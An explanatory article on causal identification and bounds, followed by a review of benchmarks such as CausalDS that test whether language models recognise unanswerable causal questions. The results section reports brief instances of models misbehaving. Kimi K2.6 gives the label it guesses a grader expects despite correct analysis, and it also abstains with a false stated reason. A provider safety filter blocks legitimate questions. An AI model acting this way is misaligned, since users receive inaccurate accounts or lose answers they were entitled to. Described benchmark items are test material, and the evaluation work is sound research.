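In all three, gaming and aggression are connected only through sleep. Among children who sleep equally badly, they are therefore unrelated. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show that the resemblance is complete. By Bayes' rule,

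$$P(x)P(z \mid x)P(y \mid z) = P(z)P(x \mid z)P(y \mid z) = P(y)P(z \mid y)P(x \mid z),$$

so any distribution that one of these graphs can produce, the other two can produce as well.

In the graph $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$, by contrast, gaming and aggression each disturb sleep, so $Z$ is a collider, a variable where two arrows meet. Gaming and aggression are unrelated among children in general, but they are related among children who sleep badly. If such a child plays no games, something else must be disturbing their sleep, so aggression is more likely.

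Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and together they form a Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, regardless of direction, and share every collider whose two causes are not linked to each other. The two chains and the fork are therefore equivalent, while the collider is the only graph in its class.

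Constraint-based discovery uses these facts to work backwards from data to graphs. Verma and Pearl's version has three steps:

1. Link two variables unless they become unrelated when some set of other variables, possibly empty, is held fixed.
2. Where two unlinked variables share a neighbour, check whether holding the neighbour fixed as well makes them related. If it does, draw both arrows into the neighbour.
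3. Add any arrow whose reverse would create a new collider or a loop.

Suppose the researchers also record low marks at school. In reality, gaming and aggression both disturb sleep, and poor sleep lowers marks. Step 1 links sleep to each of the other three variables and finds no other links. Step 2 draws arrows from gaming and aggression into sleep. An arrow from marks into sleep would create a second collider that the data contradict, so step 3 draws the arrow from sleep to marks, and the procedure has then recovered the whole graph.

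For a chain or a fork, by contrast, it returns $X - Z - Y$ with no arrowheads. This is correct because the data are consistent with three graphs. Verma and Pearl call such a partly directed graph a pattern, which compactly represents an admissible set.

So observation can sometimes reveal the direction of a cause. Verma and Pearl call one variable a genuine cause of another if the arrow appears in every model consistent with the data, including models with hidden variables. In the school example, poor sleep is a genuine cause of low marks. If a hidden variable caused both, sleep would be a collider between gaming and that variable, and gaming and marks would be related among children who sleep equally badly. In the example, they are unrelated among those children. The arrow from gaming to sleep is less certain, since a hidden common cause of gaming and poor sleep could produce the same data.

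### Working out an effect from a graph

Once researchers have chosen a graph, from data or from knowledge of the subject, they can check whether it makes an effect identifiable. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines identifiability in the same way as Koopmans and Reiersol. An effect is identifiable from a graph if any two models that have this graph and produce the same observed distribution also give the same $P(y \mid do(x))$. If the graph for the treatment study has an arrow from treatment to recovery and a hidden common cause of both, the effect isn't identifiable.

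Measuring the right extra variable can change that. A back-door path is a route from $X$ to $Y$ that starts with an arrow pointing into $X$, and it can create an association that has nothing to do with the effect of $X$. Holding fixed the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path. A collider blocks it already, and holding the collider fixed opens it, so adjusting for more variables is not always better. If a set of variables $Z$ that $X$ does not affect blocks every back-door path, then

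$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop that symptom. High blood pressure therefore lies on the back-door path. Their equations imply these survival rates:

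| | Share of patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Weighting each row by its share of patients gives 25% survival if everyone takes the drug and 40% if no one does. The drug looked helpful because doctors mostly gave it to the patients it helps.

The formula works only if every group includes both treated and untreated people. In the hidden-trait account of the treatment study, recording the trait would not be enough to use the formula, because everyone with the trait takes the treatment.

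Sometimes an effect is identifiable even though nobody can measure the hidden cause. Suppose the treatment works only by clearing an infection, and the hidden trait affects who takes the treatment and who recovers but has no direct influence on the infection. The graph is $X \to Z \to Y$, with a hidden cause of $X$ and $Y$, and it satisfies what Pearl named the front-door criterion. The formula is

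$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(z \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(x')\,P(y \mid x', z).$$

Suppose the infection clears in 80% of treated people and 20% of untreated people. No hidden cause confounds this comparison, so the treatment raises the chance of clearing by 60 points. Suppose that among the treated, 75% of those whose infection clears recover, compared with 50% of those whose infection doesn't. Among the untreated, the rates are 60% and 35%. These figures reproduce the original table. Clearing the infection raises recovery by 25 points in both groups, so if the graph is right, the treatment raises recovery by 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, or 15 points, and both of the original accounts are wrong.

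### A procedure that finds the formula or proves there is none

The back-door and front-door criteria cover only some graphs. Pearl's do-calculus is more general. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain $do$. One rule drops an irrelevant observation, another exchanges an action for an observation, and the last drops an action that makes no difference. Each rule applies when the graph, with certain arrows removed, shows that the relevant variables are independent. For example, the exchange

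$$P(y \mid do(x), w) = P(y \mid x, w)$$

is valid when no unblocked back-door path leads from $X$ to $Y$ once $W$ is held fixed. If a series of such steps removes every $do$, the result is a formula that observational data can fill in.

The rules don't specify the order in which to apply them, so someone who fails to find a formula may have missed one that exists. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) describes an algorithm, ID, that determines whether a formula exists. It discards variables that cannot affect the outcome, then splits the remaining problem into groups of variables connected by hidden causes. For each group, it writes a formula, starts again on a smaller problem, or stops and reports failure.

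*On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer, 2026) follows the algorithm line by line through the front-door graph. The algorithm first splits the problem into a part for $Z$ and a part for $Y$. The part for $Z$ returns $P(z \mid x)$. For $Y$, it isolates $X$ and $Y$, which share a hidden cause, and averages over $X$ to get the inner sum in the front-door formula. It then multiplies the two parts and sums over $Z$.

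When the algorithm fails, it returns a piece of the graph that Shpitser and Pearl call a hedge. Anyone can use a hedge to build two models with the same observations but different effects. The simplest hedge has an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ and a hidden cause of both. Let the hidden cause be a fair coin, and let $X$ match the coin unless someone intervenes. In one model, $Y$ is 1 when $X$ and the coin differ, and 0 otherwise. In the other, $Y$ is always 0. Without intervention, $Y$ is therefore always 0 in both models. If someone sets $X$ by hand, $Y$ is 1 half the time in the first model and never in the second.

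Shpitser and Pearl proved that an effect is identifiable exactly when the graph contains no hedge for it or for part of it. They also proved that the do-calculus is complete, meaning its rules can derive every identifiable effect. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) gives a separate proof of the same result.

Lodato and colleagues confirm that the ID algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the graph, and programmers have implemented the algorithm in R and Python. A computer can therefore label a causal question as settled or unsettled without relying on anyone's opinion, which makes the algorithm useful for grading language models.

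### Why observation is almost never enough without assumptions

Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish three levels of causal question: which variables are associated, what would happen if somebody acted, and what would have happened to a particular person if things had gone differently. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete information at one level does not determine the answers at the levels above.

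"Almost every" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between observation and action there are no exceptions, because for any model there is another that produces the same observations but different effects. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a related theorem in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, using a topological definition of rarity.

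A randomised trial measures the average effect of a treatment, but it can leave open what would have happened to a particular patient without it. This gap is easy to miss because people often think of a randomised trial as the final word. Suppose 50% of patients recover in both arms of a trial. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half who would otherwise have died and kill the half who would otherwise have lived. Both possibilities produce the same results, so if a patient took the treatment and died, the trial cannot show whether the treatment was to blame.

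The theorem applies to data without any causal assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an old slogan of the field on this point, "no causes-in, no causes-out". Causal conclusions are still possible with such assumptions, and the back-door and front-door formulas show how much a few of them can add.

### Bounds

When the assumptions are too weak to determine an effect exactly, the data may still confine it to a range. This is called partial identification, an approach the economist Charles Manski pioneered around 1990.

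It is easiest to explain with potential outcomes, the notation that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace back to work by Jerzy Neyman in 1923. Each person has an outcome $Y(1)$ with the treatment and an outcome $Y(0)$ without it, and we only ever see one of them. The average effect is $E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) sets out the step behind Manski's bounds, which is to split each average into a part that the data show and a part that they can't. In the treatment study,

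$$E[Y(1)] = 0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times q_1, \qquad E[Y(0)] = 0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times q_0.$$

Here $q_1$ is the recovery rate that the untreated people would have had with treatment, and $q_0$ is the rate that the treated people would have had without it. Nobody observed either, but both must lie between 0 and 1. So $E[Y(1)]$ lies between 0.35 and 0.85, and $E[Y(0)]$ between 0.20 and 0.70. The effect is smallest when $E[Y(1)]$ is as low as possible and $E[Y(0)]$ as high as possible:

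$$0.35 - 0.70 = -0.35 \quad \le \quad \text{effect} \quad \le \quad 0.85 - 0.20 = 0.65.$$

The width of this range is exactly 1, as it always is for a yes-or-no treatment and outcome without added assumptions. Before the study, the effect could have been anything from −1 to 1, so the study halved the range. But the range always includes zero, so the data alone cannot show whether a treatment helps or harms. The tutorial *Introduction to Partial Identification* gives a job-training example in which the true effect is 0.27 and the bounds run from −0.298 to 0.702.

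Extra assumptions narrow the range. *Manski Bounds*, a set of lecture notes, describes two that don't require ruling out hidden traits. Monotone treatment response means here that the treatment never hurts anyone, so the effect can't be negative. Monotone treatment selection means that the people who took the treatment would have done at least as well, on average, as the people who didn't, whether both groups were treated or neither was. Under this second assumption, $q_1$ is at most 0.70 and $q_0$ is at least 0.40, so the effect is at most 0.30.

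| Assumption | Range for the effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.35 to 0.65 |
| The treatment never hurts anyone | 0 to 0.65 |
| Treated people would have done at least as well anyway | −0.35 to 0.30 |
| Both of the above | 0 to 0.30 |
| No confounding | exactly 0.30 |

Under both assumptions, the two original accounts are at the ends of the range. A table like this is useful in a report because readers can stop at the last assumption they believe.

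An instrumental variable can also narrow the range. It changes who gets the treatment but affects recovery in no other way. Rainfall serves a similar purpose in Koopmans's market. Suppose a lottery offered the treatment to half the people, and 90% of winners but only 10% of losers took it. Suppose also that, among both winners and losers, 70% of treated people and 40% of untreated people recovered, so the overall table is unchanged.

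Because the lottery was random, the average of $Y(1)$ must be the same for winners and losers. Among the winners, 63% took the treatment and recovered, and 10% went untreated, so $E[Y(1)]$ lies between 0.63 and 0.73. Among the losers, 36% went untreated and recovered, and 10% took the treatment, so $E[Y(0)]$ lies between 0.36 and 0.46. The effect is therefore between 0.17 and 0.37, and zero is no longer possible.

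*Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* credits Manski with the tightest bounds when the instrument leaves average outcomes unchanged. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl later used linear programming to find the tightest bounds under the stronger condition that the instrument is independent of everything hidden about a person. Their bounds can be narrower than Manski's, but in this example they are the same.

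Good instrumental variables are hard to find. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* examines a weaker condition, under which average outcomes may rise with the variable but not fall. Patients' health at the start of a study might meet that condition, since healthier patients should recover at least as often as sicker ones, with or without the treatment.

### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds show what follows from a given assumption. Sensitivity analysis works out how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed.

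Suppose that the treated people in the study would have recovered more often than the untreated people by some amount $\delta$, whether both groups had the treatment or neither did. Then $q_1 = 0.70 - \delta$ and $q_0 = 0.40 + \delta$, and the effect is

$$(0.70 - 0.5\,\delta) - (0.40 + 0.5\,\delta) = 0.30 - \delta.$$

With no confounding, $\delta$ is 0 and the effect is 0.30. The effect is zero when $\delta$ is 0.30, as in the hidden-trait account, so anyone who claims that confounding explains the whole result is claiming a hidden difference of 30 percentage points.

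This makes the disagreement easier to investigate. Suppose that good general health raises the chance of recovery by 40 percentage points, and that 75% of the treated people had it but only 25% of the untreated. It would then account for 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 of the difference in recovery rates, leaving an effect of 0.10. Researchers can check whether any known trait affects recovery that strongly and differs that much between the groups. They cannot measure $\delta$ from the table, so they still have to make a judgement about a definite number.

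### Where these methods can mislead

Every answer from the ID algorithm depends on the graph. If the hidden trait also helps people clear the infection, the front-door formula will still produce 0.15, which may be wrong. The proof that the effect is identifiable remains valid for the graph as drawn, but that graph is wrong. A report that relies on such a proof should therefore name the missing arrows that matter most. The front-door result, for example, assumes that no hidden cause affects both the infection and recovery. These methods also usually assume that the graph has no loops, although aggression and gaming might well reinforce each other.

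Discovering the graph from data requires a further assumption, now usually called faithfulness. Under this assumption, when two variables look unrelated, it is because of the graph's structure and not because two effects happen to cancel. Verma and Pearl cite a proof by Spirtes and colleagues that, under reasonable conditions, exact cancellation has probability zero.

Near-cancellation is a more serious problem, because real samples are finite. Suppose exercise lowers weight directly but also increases appetite, which raises weight, and the two effects almost cancel, leaving a correlation of 0.01. In a sample of 1,000 people, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.03, so a discovery algorithm would probably remove the link between exercise and weight. Because the two are related among people with equal appetites, it would then treat appetite as a collider, a common effect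 of both. The resulting graph would show weight affecting appetite, which is backwards, and no effect of exercise on weight. Researchers would need about 40,000 people to begin to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero.

Large graphs make independence tests less reliable. Verma and Pearl note that the sample needed for a reliable test grows exponentially with the number of variables held fixed. An equivalence class inferred from a small sample is therefore an estimate, and the true graph may lie outside it.

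### Inferring goals from behaviour

The same problem arises in inferring what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, the method a person uses to turn goals into actions. Someone who orders cake every day may love cake and choose well, hate cake and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and act from habit. More observations don't help, because each pair of goal and planner can predict the same actions in every situation. Simplicity doesn't help much either. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives a pair about as simple as the original, and some of the simplest pairs are ones no one would find sensible, such as having no goal and following a fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires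 assumptions about what people value or how they reason, which behaviour alone cannot supply. People often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally, which suggests that they already share some of these assumptions.

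## Testing whether models notice that a causal question has no settled answer

An algorithm can prove that a given causal graph and type of data do not determine an effect, so researchers can write test questions whose correct answer is "the data do not settle this." Older benchmarks often contain no such questions. CLadder, a 2023 set of about 10,000 causal questions, includes only questions that have an answer and supplies the probabilities needed to work it out, so a model could get full marks without being able to recognize when a question has no settled answer. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes some questions with no settled answer and gives credit on them only for abstaining.

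### How CausalDS works

Each item starts from a hidden structural causal model. A program draws a causal graph, usually from standard shapes such as a chain or a fork, and adds equations that generate data. A language model then gives the variables realistic names and writes a short story about them. Automated checks compare the story with the graph and send it back for revision if an arrow is missing or reversed. The model taking the test reads the story and can run code. For many questions it also gets a table of data, but it never sees the equations. Both the story and the numbers are new, so the model can't recall the answer from a published study.

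Many of the tables replace some variables with several noisy measurements and give the true values for only a few rows. The noise makes an effect harder to estimate but never changes whether the effect is identifiable, which causal-inference software determines from the hidden graph.

In one story, farmers in a dry region receive a subsidy for irrigating. They irrigate a field if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil is permeable. Irrigation erodes topsoil. Permeability also affects erosion directly, because less water runs off permeable ground, but nobody has measured permeability. The graph is subsidy → irrigation → erosion, with permeability as a hidden cause of both irrigation and erosion.

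The question is which observed variables a researcher must *not* adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. The model can return a list of variables, "no_backdoor" if adjustment won't work but some other method identifies the effect, or "non_id" if no method does. The correct answer is "non_id".

A program grades the answers. When an effect is not identifiable, it counts any number as a missed abstention, even one that matches the effect in the hidden model. When the effect is identifiable, it counts abstaining as a false abstention. It scores other answers by type. Signs and labels are right or wrong, estimates lose marks for their distance from the true value, and 95% intervals lose marks for being wide or for missing the true value.

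### How twelve models did

Leban and colleagues gave twelve models two exams, three times each. The realistic exam has 100 questions, 16 of them with no settled answer. Its mix of topics and methods largely follows published studies, but far more of its questions are unsettled. In the studies they drew on, 99.6% of the effects were identifiable, since researchers seldom publish a study when its data can't answer the question they asked. The hard exam has 200 questions, 56 of them unsettled, and much noisier data.

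The models understood the stories. Seventeen questions on the realistic exam asked for the causal graph, and the models recovered it perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. They differed much more in recognising what the graph left open:

| Model | Realistic: right when settled | Missed abstention | False abstention | Hard: right when settled | Missed abstention | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
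| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 4% | 0% | 78% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 22% | 6% | 64% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 39% | 2% | 88% | 48% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 79% | 31% | 12% |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 98% | 41% | 11% | 86% | 20% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 42% | 4% | 85% | 18% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 48% | 0% | 87% | 15% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 48% | 4% | 85% | 9% | 8% |
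| Qwen 3.6 35B | 90% | 53% | 6% | 77% | 34% | 19% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 54% | 0% | 82% | 22% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 96% | 64% | 2% | 86% | 48% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89% | 65% | 6% | 70% | 45% | 20% |

"Right when settled" covers identifiable questions with a right-or-wrong answer, such as the sign of an effect. The abstention errors are percentages of a total that includes all the unsettled questions and any settled ones on which the model abstained. On the realistic exam, a provider's safety filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 from answering some questions, and the grader counted these as failures.

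Claude Opus 4.8 got every settled question of this kind right on the realistic exam, but it failed to abstain 40% of the time when the question was unsettled. Several other models got nearly all of the settled questions right but abstained on only about half of the unsettled ones. With just 16 unsettled questions, small differences between models mean little, but GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of the rest. In three attempts at both exams, it abstained every time on all but one of the unsettled questions.

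On the hard exam, eleven of the twelve models answered fewer of the unsettled questions, where they should have abstained, but all twelve also abstained on more questions that had a settled answer. The mix of questions explains part of the improvement. Thirteen of the 56 unsettled questions involved a hidden cause with two imperfect stand-ins, and ten models abstained on at least 92% of these.

Recognising an unsettled question is a different skill from estimating an effect. GPT-6 Astra has the best overall score on the realistic exam but ranks fourth on the hard exam, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The overall score includes numerical answers, and Astra's 95% intervals did badly on noisy data.

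Most models were inconsistent from one attempt to the next. The realistic exam has five unsettled questions that ask directly about identification. Qwen 3.6 35B abstained at least once on all five, but in all three attempts on only one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash abstained at least once on four, but in all three attempts on none. A user who asks such a model once could easily get a wrong answer to a question it sometimes gets right.

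### The instrument error

Across both exams, the models claimed 796 times that an effect was identifiable when it was not. In 502 of these cases, the graph was built around an instrumental variable, or instrument, like the treatment lottery in the previous section. In another 243, a larger graph contained something similar.

The subsidy in the irrigation story is a good instrument. It changes how many fields farmers irrigate, affects erosion only through irrigation and is unrelated to the soil. But farmers with impermeable subsoil never irrigate, whatever the subsidy. Comparing high and low subsidies can therefore show what irrigation does to permeable fields but not what it would do to impermeable ones, and the question was about the average over all fields.

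The treatment lottery shows the size of the gap. In that example, 90% of winners and 10% of losers took the treatment, and 67% of winners and 43% of losers recovered.

Suppose nobody does the opposite of what the lottery encourages. Then 80% of people take the treatment only if they win, 10% always take it and 10% never do. The lottery changes what happens only to the 80%, so they account for the whole 24-point difference, and the average effect on them is 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. The average for everybody is

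$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times a + 0.1 \times n,$$

where $a$ is the effect on people who always take the treatment and $n$ the effect on people who never do. Nobody sees the first group without the treatment or the second group with it, so the average effect could still be anywhere in the earlier range of 0.17 to 0.37. A model that reports 0.30 for everyone has answered a different question.

Seven of the twelve models answered "no_backdoor" to the irrigation question in all three attempts, but their written reasoning differed. Gemma 4 26B, which also gave this answer, simply asserted that the instrument identified the effect. Claude Opus 4.8 noted the difficulty but assumed that the effects were linear, which the story doesn't state. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the instrument gives only a local effect, then guessed that the question came from "a course or dataset where they expect no_backdoor".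 Gemini 3.1 Pro began with the same mistaken answer but noticed that the story's threshold for irrigating ruled out the linear equations that would have justified it, and changed its answer to "non_id".

A model can therefore analyze a question correctly and still give the wrong label, as Kimi K2.6 did. Grading only the label measures what a user would be told, which matters most in practice, but it shows little about which part of the problem the model got wrong.

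More work didn't usually help. Leban and colleagues read the records of eight leading models and found that in 61% of wrong answers of this right-or-wrong kind, the error was already present when the model first committed to a plan. When a question on the hard exam had no settled answer, a typical response that wrongly claimed identification used 116,000 tokens, compared with 26,000 for a correct abstention. The models often ran a full statistical analysis of a quantity the data could not determine.

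### The right label depends on the assumptions allowed

Whether the lottery settles the average effect depends on what a researcher may assume:

| Assumptions | Average effect on everyone |
|---|---|
| The lottery is a valid instrument | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Also, nobody does the opposite of what it encourages | 0.17 to 0.37 (exactly 0.30 for people who follow the lottery) |
| Also, the average effect is the same in all three groups | exactly 0.30 |

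Declining to give a single number is right under the first two sets of assumptions but wrong under the third. An economist who has good reason to think the groups respond alike can report 0.30. That assumption looks doubtful in the irrigation story, since water behaves differently on permeable and impermeable ground.

CausalDS does not allow the third assumption. Its identification questions include an instruction not to assume that effects are the same for everyone or that the equations have a particular form. But the published prompt for *estimating* an average effect omits this instruction. It requires an empty answer if the effect is not identifiable "from the observational distribution over the conceptual variables", which could reasonably be read as still allowing a common modelling assumption.

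This may explain part of a gap in the results. On the hard exam, Claude Opus 4.8 abstained on 88% of the unsettled questions that asked about identification but only 52% of those that asked for an estimate of the average effect. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 79% and 36%. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash abstained more often on the estimation questions (92%) than on the identification questions (83%), so the prompt cannot be the only cause. Adding the missing instruction to the estimation prompt and repeating the exam would show how much the instruction matters.

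### Should bounds count as a wrong answer?

The reply "between 0.17 and 0.37" to the lottery question would be correct and more useful than a refusal, but CausalDS would mark it as a missed abstention. Leban and colleagues acknowledge that the abstention score therefore measures whether a model adopts their standard of identification, and that other defensible analyses get no credit.

One practical reason for the rule is that the questions ask for one value, so a range does not answer them as written. Accepting any range would also let a model avoid every difficult question by giving a very wide one. Often, no useful range exists. About 59% of the questions on each exam have a continuous outcome, such as tons of soil lost per hectare. In that example, the average effect has no finite bounds unless something limits how much soil irrigation could wash away from an impermeable field.

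The rule probably doesn't explain most of the errors. Of the 796 false claims of identification, 346 came from questions that asked for a label or a set of variables, where a model had no opportunity to give bounds. In the other cases that Leban and colleagues describe in detail, the models treated the effect as having a single value.

Still, the rule would be a bad one to train on, because it would teach a model to ignore what the data do show. A user deciding whether to offer the treatment would want to know that the effect is at least 0.17. For yes-or-no treatments and outcomes, a grader could compute the tightest range for the effect that the data allow and give full credit only to a model that reported it.

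### Refusing a question that the data do settle

Many false abstentions happened on front-door graphs, such as the one in which a treatment works only by clearing an infection. The effect is identifiable despite the hidden trait, but a model that stops its analysis at the trait will abstain. On one such question, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.5 and K2-MoVA abstained in all three attempts, while six other models gave a number every time.

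In both kinds of error, models seem to base their answer on a familiar feature of the graph, answering that the effect is identifiable when there is an instrument and that it is not when there is a hidden common cause. Each rule is often right, so a test needs graphs where that rule gives the wrong answer.

Noisy data can also lead a model to make a false claim about the graph. Leban and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 ten settled questions, each with clean, noisier and very noisy data. It answered all ten at the first two noise levels. With the very noisy data it abstained on two, both with front-door graphs, and gave the false reason that the graph did not identify the effect. The graphs had not changed, and the model had already started to compute the estimates. An honest reply would have been that the data settle the question in principle but that this table gives only a rough answer.

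The wording of the story also affected the answers. In another experiment, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 35B were given each problem as four different stories with identical numbers. Most answers barely changed, but on a front-door problem both models abstained for the same two stories and tried to estimate the effect for the other two. On an unsettled problem, Qwen answered correctly for three stories but claimed that the effect could be identified when the story involved rain gauges and satellites. It used the two instruments' readings as a substitute for the true rainfall, which requires further assumptions that it neither stated nor checked. These experiments used one attempt per story, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

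### Applying evidence to the wrong question

Before deciding whether evidence settles a question, a model has to recognise which question the evidence is about. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) tested this with 49 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair contain identical evidence but questions about different causal claims.

In one example, researchers send households letters reminding them to install a smart meter, and use the letters as an instrument for installation. Households that cannot install a meter also cut their electricity use after getting a letter, because the letters contain tips on saving energy. This finding is evidence against the claim that the letters affect electricity use only through installation. It is irrelevant to whether landlords' renovation plans provide another route from the letters to electricity use.

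The model must choose one of four labels: the evidence favours the condition in question, challenges it, addresses it but leaves it unresolved, or concerns a different target. A pair counts as correct only if the model labels both prompts correctly, so it can't succeed just by noticing that the evidence sounds bad. Two human reviewers independently gave the same label to 95 of the 98 prompts.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave its highest score to the right option for both prompts in only 4 of the 49 pairs. Kong and Li then trained a simple linear classifier on 144 other prompts to predict the label from the model's internal activations, and it got 21 pairs right. Part of that gain could come from the extra training, but a classifier trained on the same prompts with only the model's scores for the four options as input got 8 right. Classifiers similar to the first got 21 pairs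 right for Qwen3-8B and 18 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

So the activations contain information about the match between evidence and question that the answers don't fully reflect. This doesn't show that the model uses that information when it writes, and larger models may do better. "Unresolved" is never the right label for any of the 49 pairs, so the test measures whether a model can tell relevant from irrelevant evidence, but not whether it can tell when relevant evidence is inconclusive.

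A larger sample may help a researcher whose evidence is relevant but weak, but it will not help if the evidence concerns another question.

### Naming the design of a real study

CausalDS is synthetic, so a model that does well on it could still struggle with the missing data and ambiguous variables of a real study. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) has 174 causal questions based on 139 real datasets from 73 published papers and three textbooks.

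For each question, a model must estimate the effect and describe the research design in a fixed format. It names the general strategy, such as using an instrument or comparing trends over time, and the exact quantity the strategy estimates. It also lists the treatment, the outcome, the variables to adjust for, and details such as which variable is the instrument. The adjustment variables must include everything the design needs and nothing that would bias the result, such as a variable the treatment affects.

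A leading language model chose the right general strategy for 81% of the questions, but its full description of the design was correct for only 38%. Naming a suitable strategy is evidently much easier than specifying a version that works. Errors appeared in 62% of the descriptions, but only 19% had the wrong strategy, so a grader that checked only the strategy's name would have missed more than half of the faulty designs.

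Sawarni and colleagues chose papers whose original strategy was clear and defensible, so every question is meant to be answerable, and the benchmark cannot show whether a model would notice when a study has no valid strategy. The model does have to specify which effect it is estimating. For an instrument, the expected quantity is usually the local effect. A model that reported 0.30 for the lottery and labelled it correctly would get credit here, while on CausalDS it would have to abstain to get credit if the question were about the average effect on everyone. Both grades would be right, because the two questions are about different groups of people.

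### Rewarding a label, a refusal or an assumption

According to Leban and colleagues, two other tests cover related skills. *CausalPitfalls*, by Du and colleagues, tests models on classic statistical traps such as confounding and selection bias, where people enter a dataset for reasons connected with the outcome. *CausalT5k*, by Geng and colleagues, presents causal claims in short narratives and gives credit for an informed refusal when the evidence is insufficient. It penalises both unsupported answers and excessive refusals, so a model cannot do well by always refusing. People wrote the types of case, a language model generated versions of them, and people reviewed those versions. This approach allows more everyday situations than a formal graph does, but the labels rely more on human judgement.

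A refusal is easy to grade and useful as a warning, but it doesn't tell the reader what to do next. A label such as "wrong target" is more specific because it identifies a mismatch the reader can fix. The design descriptions in CausalReasoningBenchmark come closest to naming an assumption. For example, choosing an instrument means assuming that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. But the model doesn't have to state that assumption or assess whether it is believable.

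CausalDS asks for a written explanation with some answers, but the grader scores only the label or value. For the irrigation study, a good explanation would be that the subsidy can reveal the effect on permeable fields, and that extending the result to every field assumes irrigation causes the same erosion on impermeable ones. Irrigating a random selection of impermeable fields would test that assumption. A grader could check each statement against the hidden model, which specifies how permeability affects irrigation and erosion.

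## Testing whether models can list every explanation that fits

A model that recognises that a question is open still has to find the explanations that fit. Many tests of this skill have an answer key with one explanation per problem, so a model loses marks for giving any other, even one that fits the evidence just as well. In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens.

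The tests used puzzles in which a model sees a few inputs with their outputs and writes a program that could have produced them. Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give 1. "Always answer 1" fits, and so does "write the digits backwards". The usual grader runs the program on pairs the model never saw. If one of these is 12 → 21, only the second program passes, although nothing in the evidence favoured it.

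He and colleagues collected 17,835 programs that reproduced everything the models had been shown, and tested them on up to four hidden pairs. The grader would have marked about 80% of them wrong. In puzzles where the answer is only "on" or "off", even the programs that passed four hidden pairs gave about 1.5 different predictions per input on average. The 80% figure treats every program that fits as equally plausible, and some were probably contrived. But the usual grader doesn't check whether a program is contrived either, since it marks sensible and contrived programs wrong for the same reason.

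### Scoring a set of explanations without an answer key

He and colleagues instead score all of a model's hypotheses together, using three measures. Consistency, which is the same as validity, is the share of hypotheses that reproduce every observation. Generalizability is the share of a fixed set of new inputs for which a hypothesis makes a prediction. In the example above, a lookup table containing only 1, 10 and 100 is consistent but gives no answer for 12.

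Diversity measures how much the predictions of the consistent hypotheses differ. Let $S$ be the set of new inputs and $P_f$ the set of input–prediction pairs that hypothesis $f$ produces on them. The two formulas are

$$\gamma = \frac{\left|\bigcup_f P_f\right|}{|S|}, \qquad \beta = \text{average over pairs } (f,g) \text{ of } \left(1 - \frac{|P_f \cap P_g|}{|P_f \cup P_g|}\right).$$

Suppose the new inputs are 0, 1 and 2. "Add one" predicts 1, 2 and 3, while "add one, but never go above 2" predicts 1, 2 and 2. Together they give four distinct input-prediction pairs for three inputs, so $\gamma$ is 4/3. They share two of those four pairs, so $\beta$ is 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. Two hypotheses that always agreed would have a $\gamma$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0. An input on which the predictions differ, here 2, is also a discriminating experiment.

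Nine models each attempted 1,500 problems. After every hypothesis, the model was shown its earlier ones and had to add a new one. A run ended after three bad hypotheses. A hypothesis was bad if its program didn't run, if it contradicted an observation, or if earlier hypotheses had already made at least 80% of its predictions.

The models produced 50,340 hypotheses, 35% of which were consistent. If all 13,500 runs ended under this rule, 40,500 of the hypotheses were inconsistent or repeated, leaving about 9,800 that were both consistent and new, fewer than one per run. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini did best. Larger models were not reliably more diverse, and Llama 3.3 70B had a lower $\beta$ than the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the totals are weak evidence about current models.

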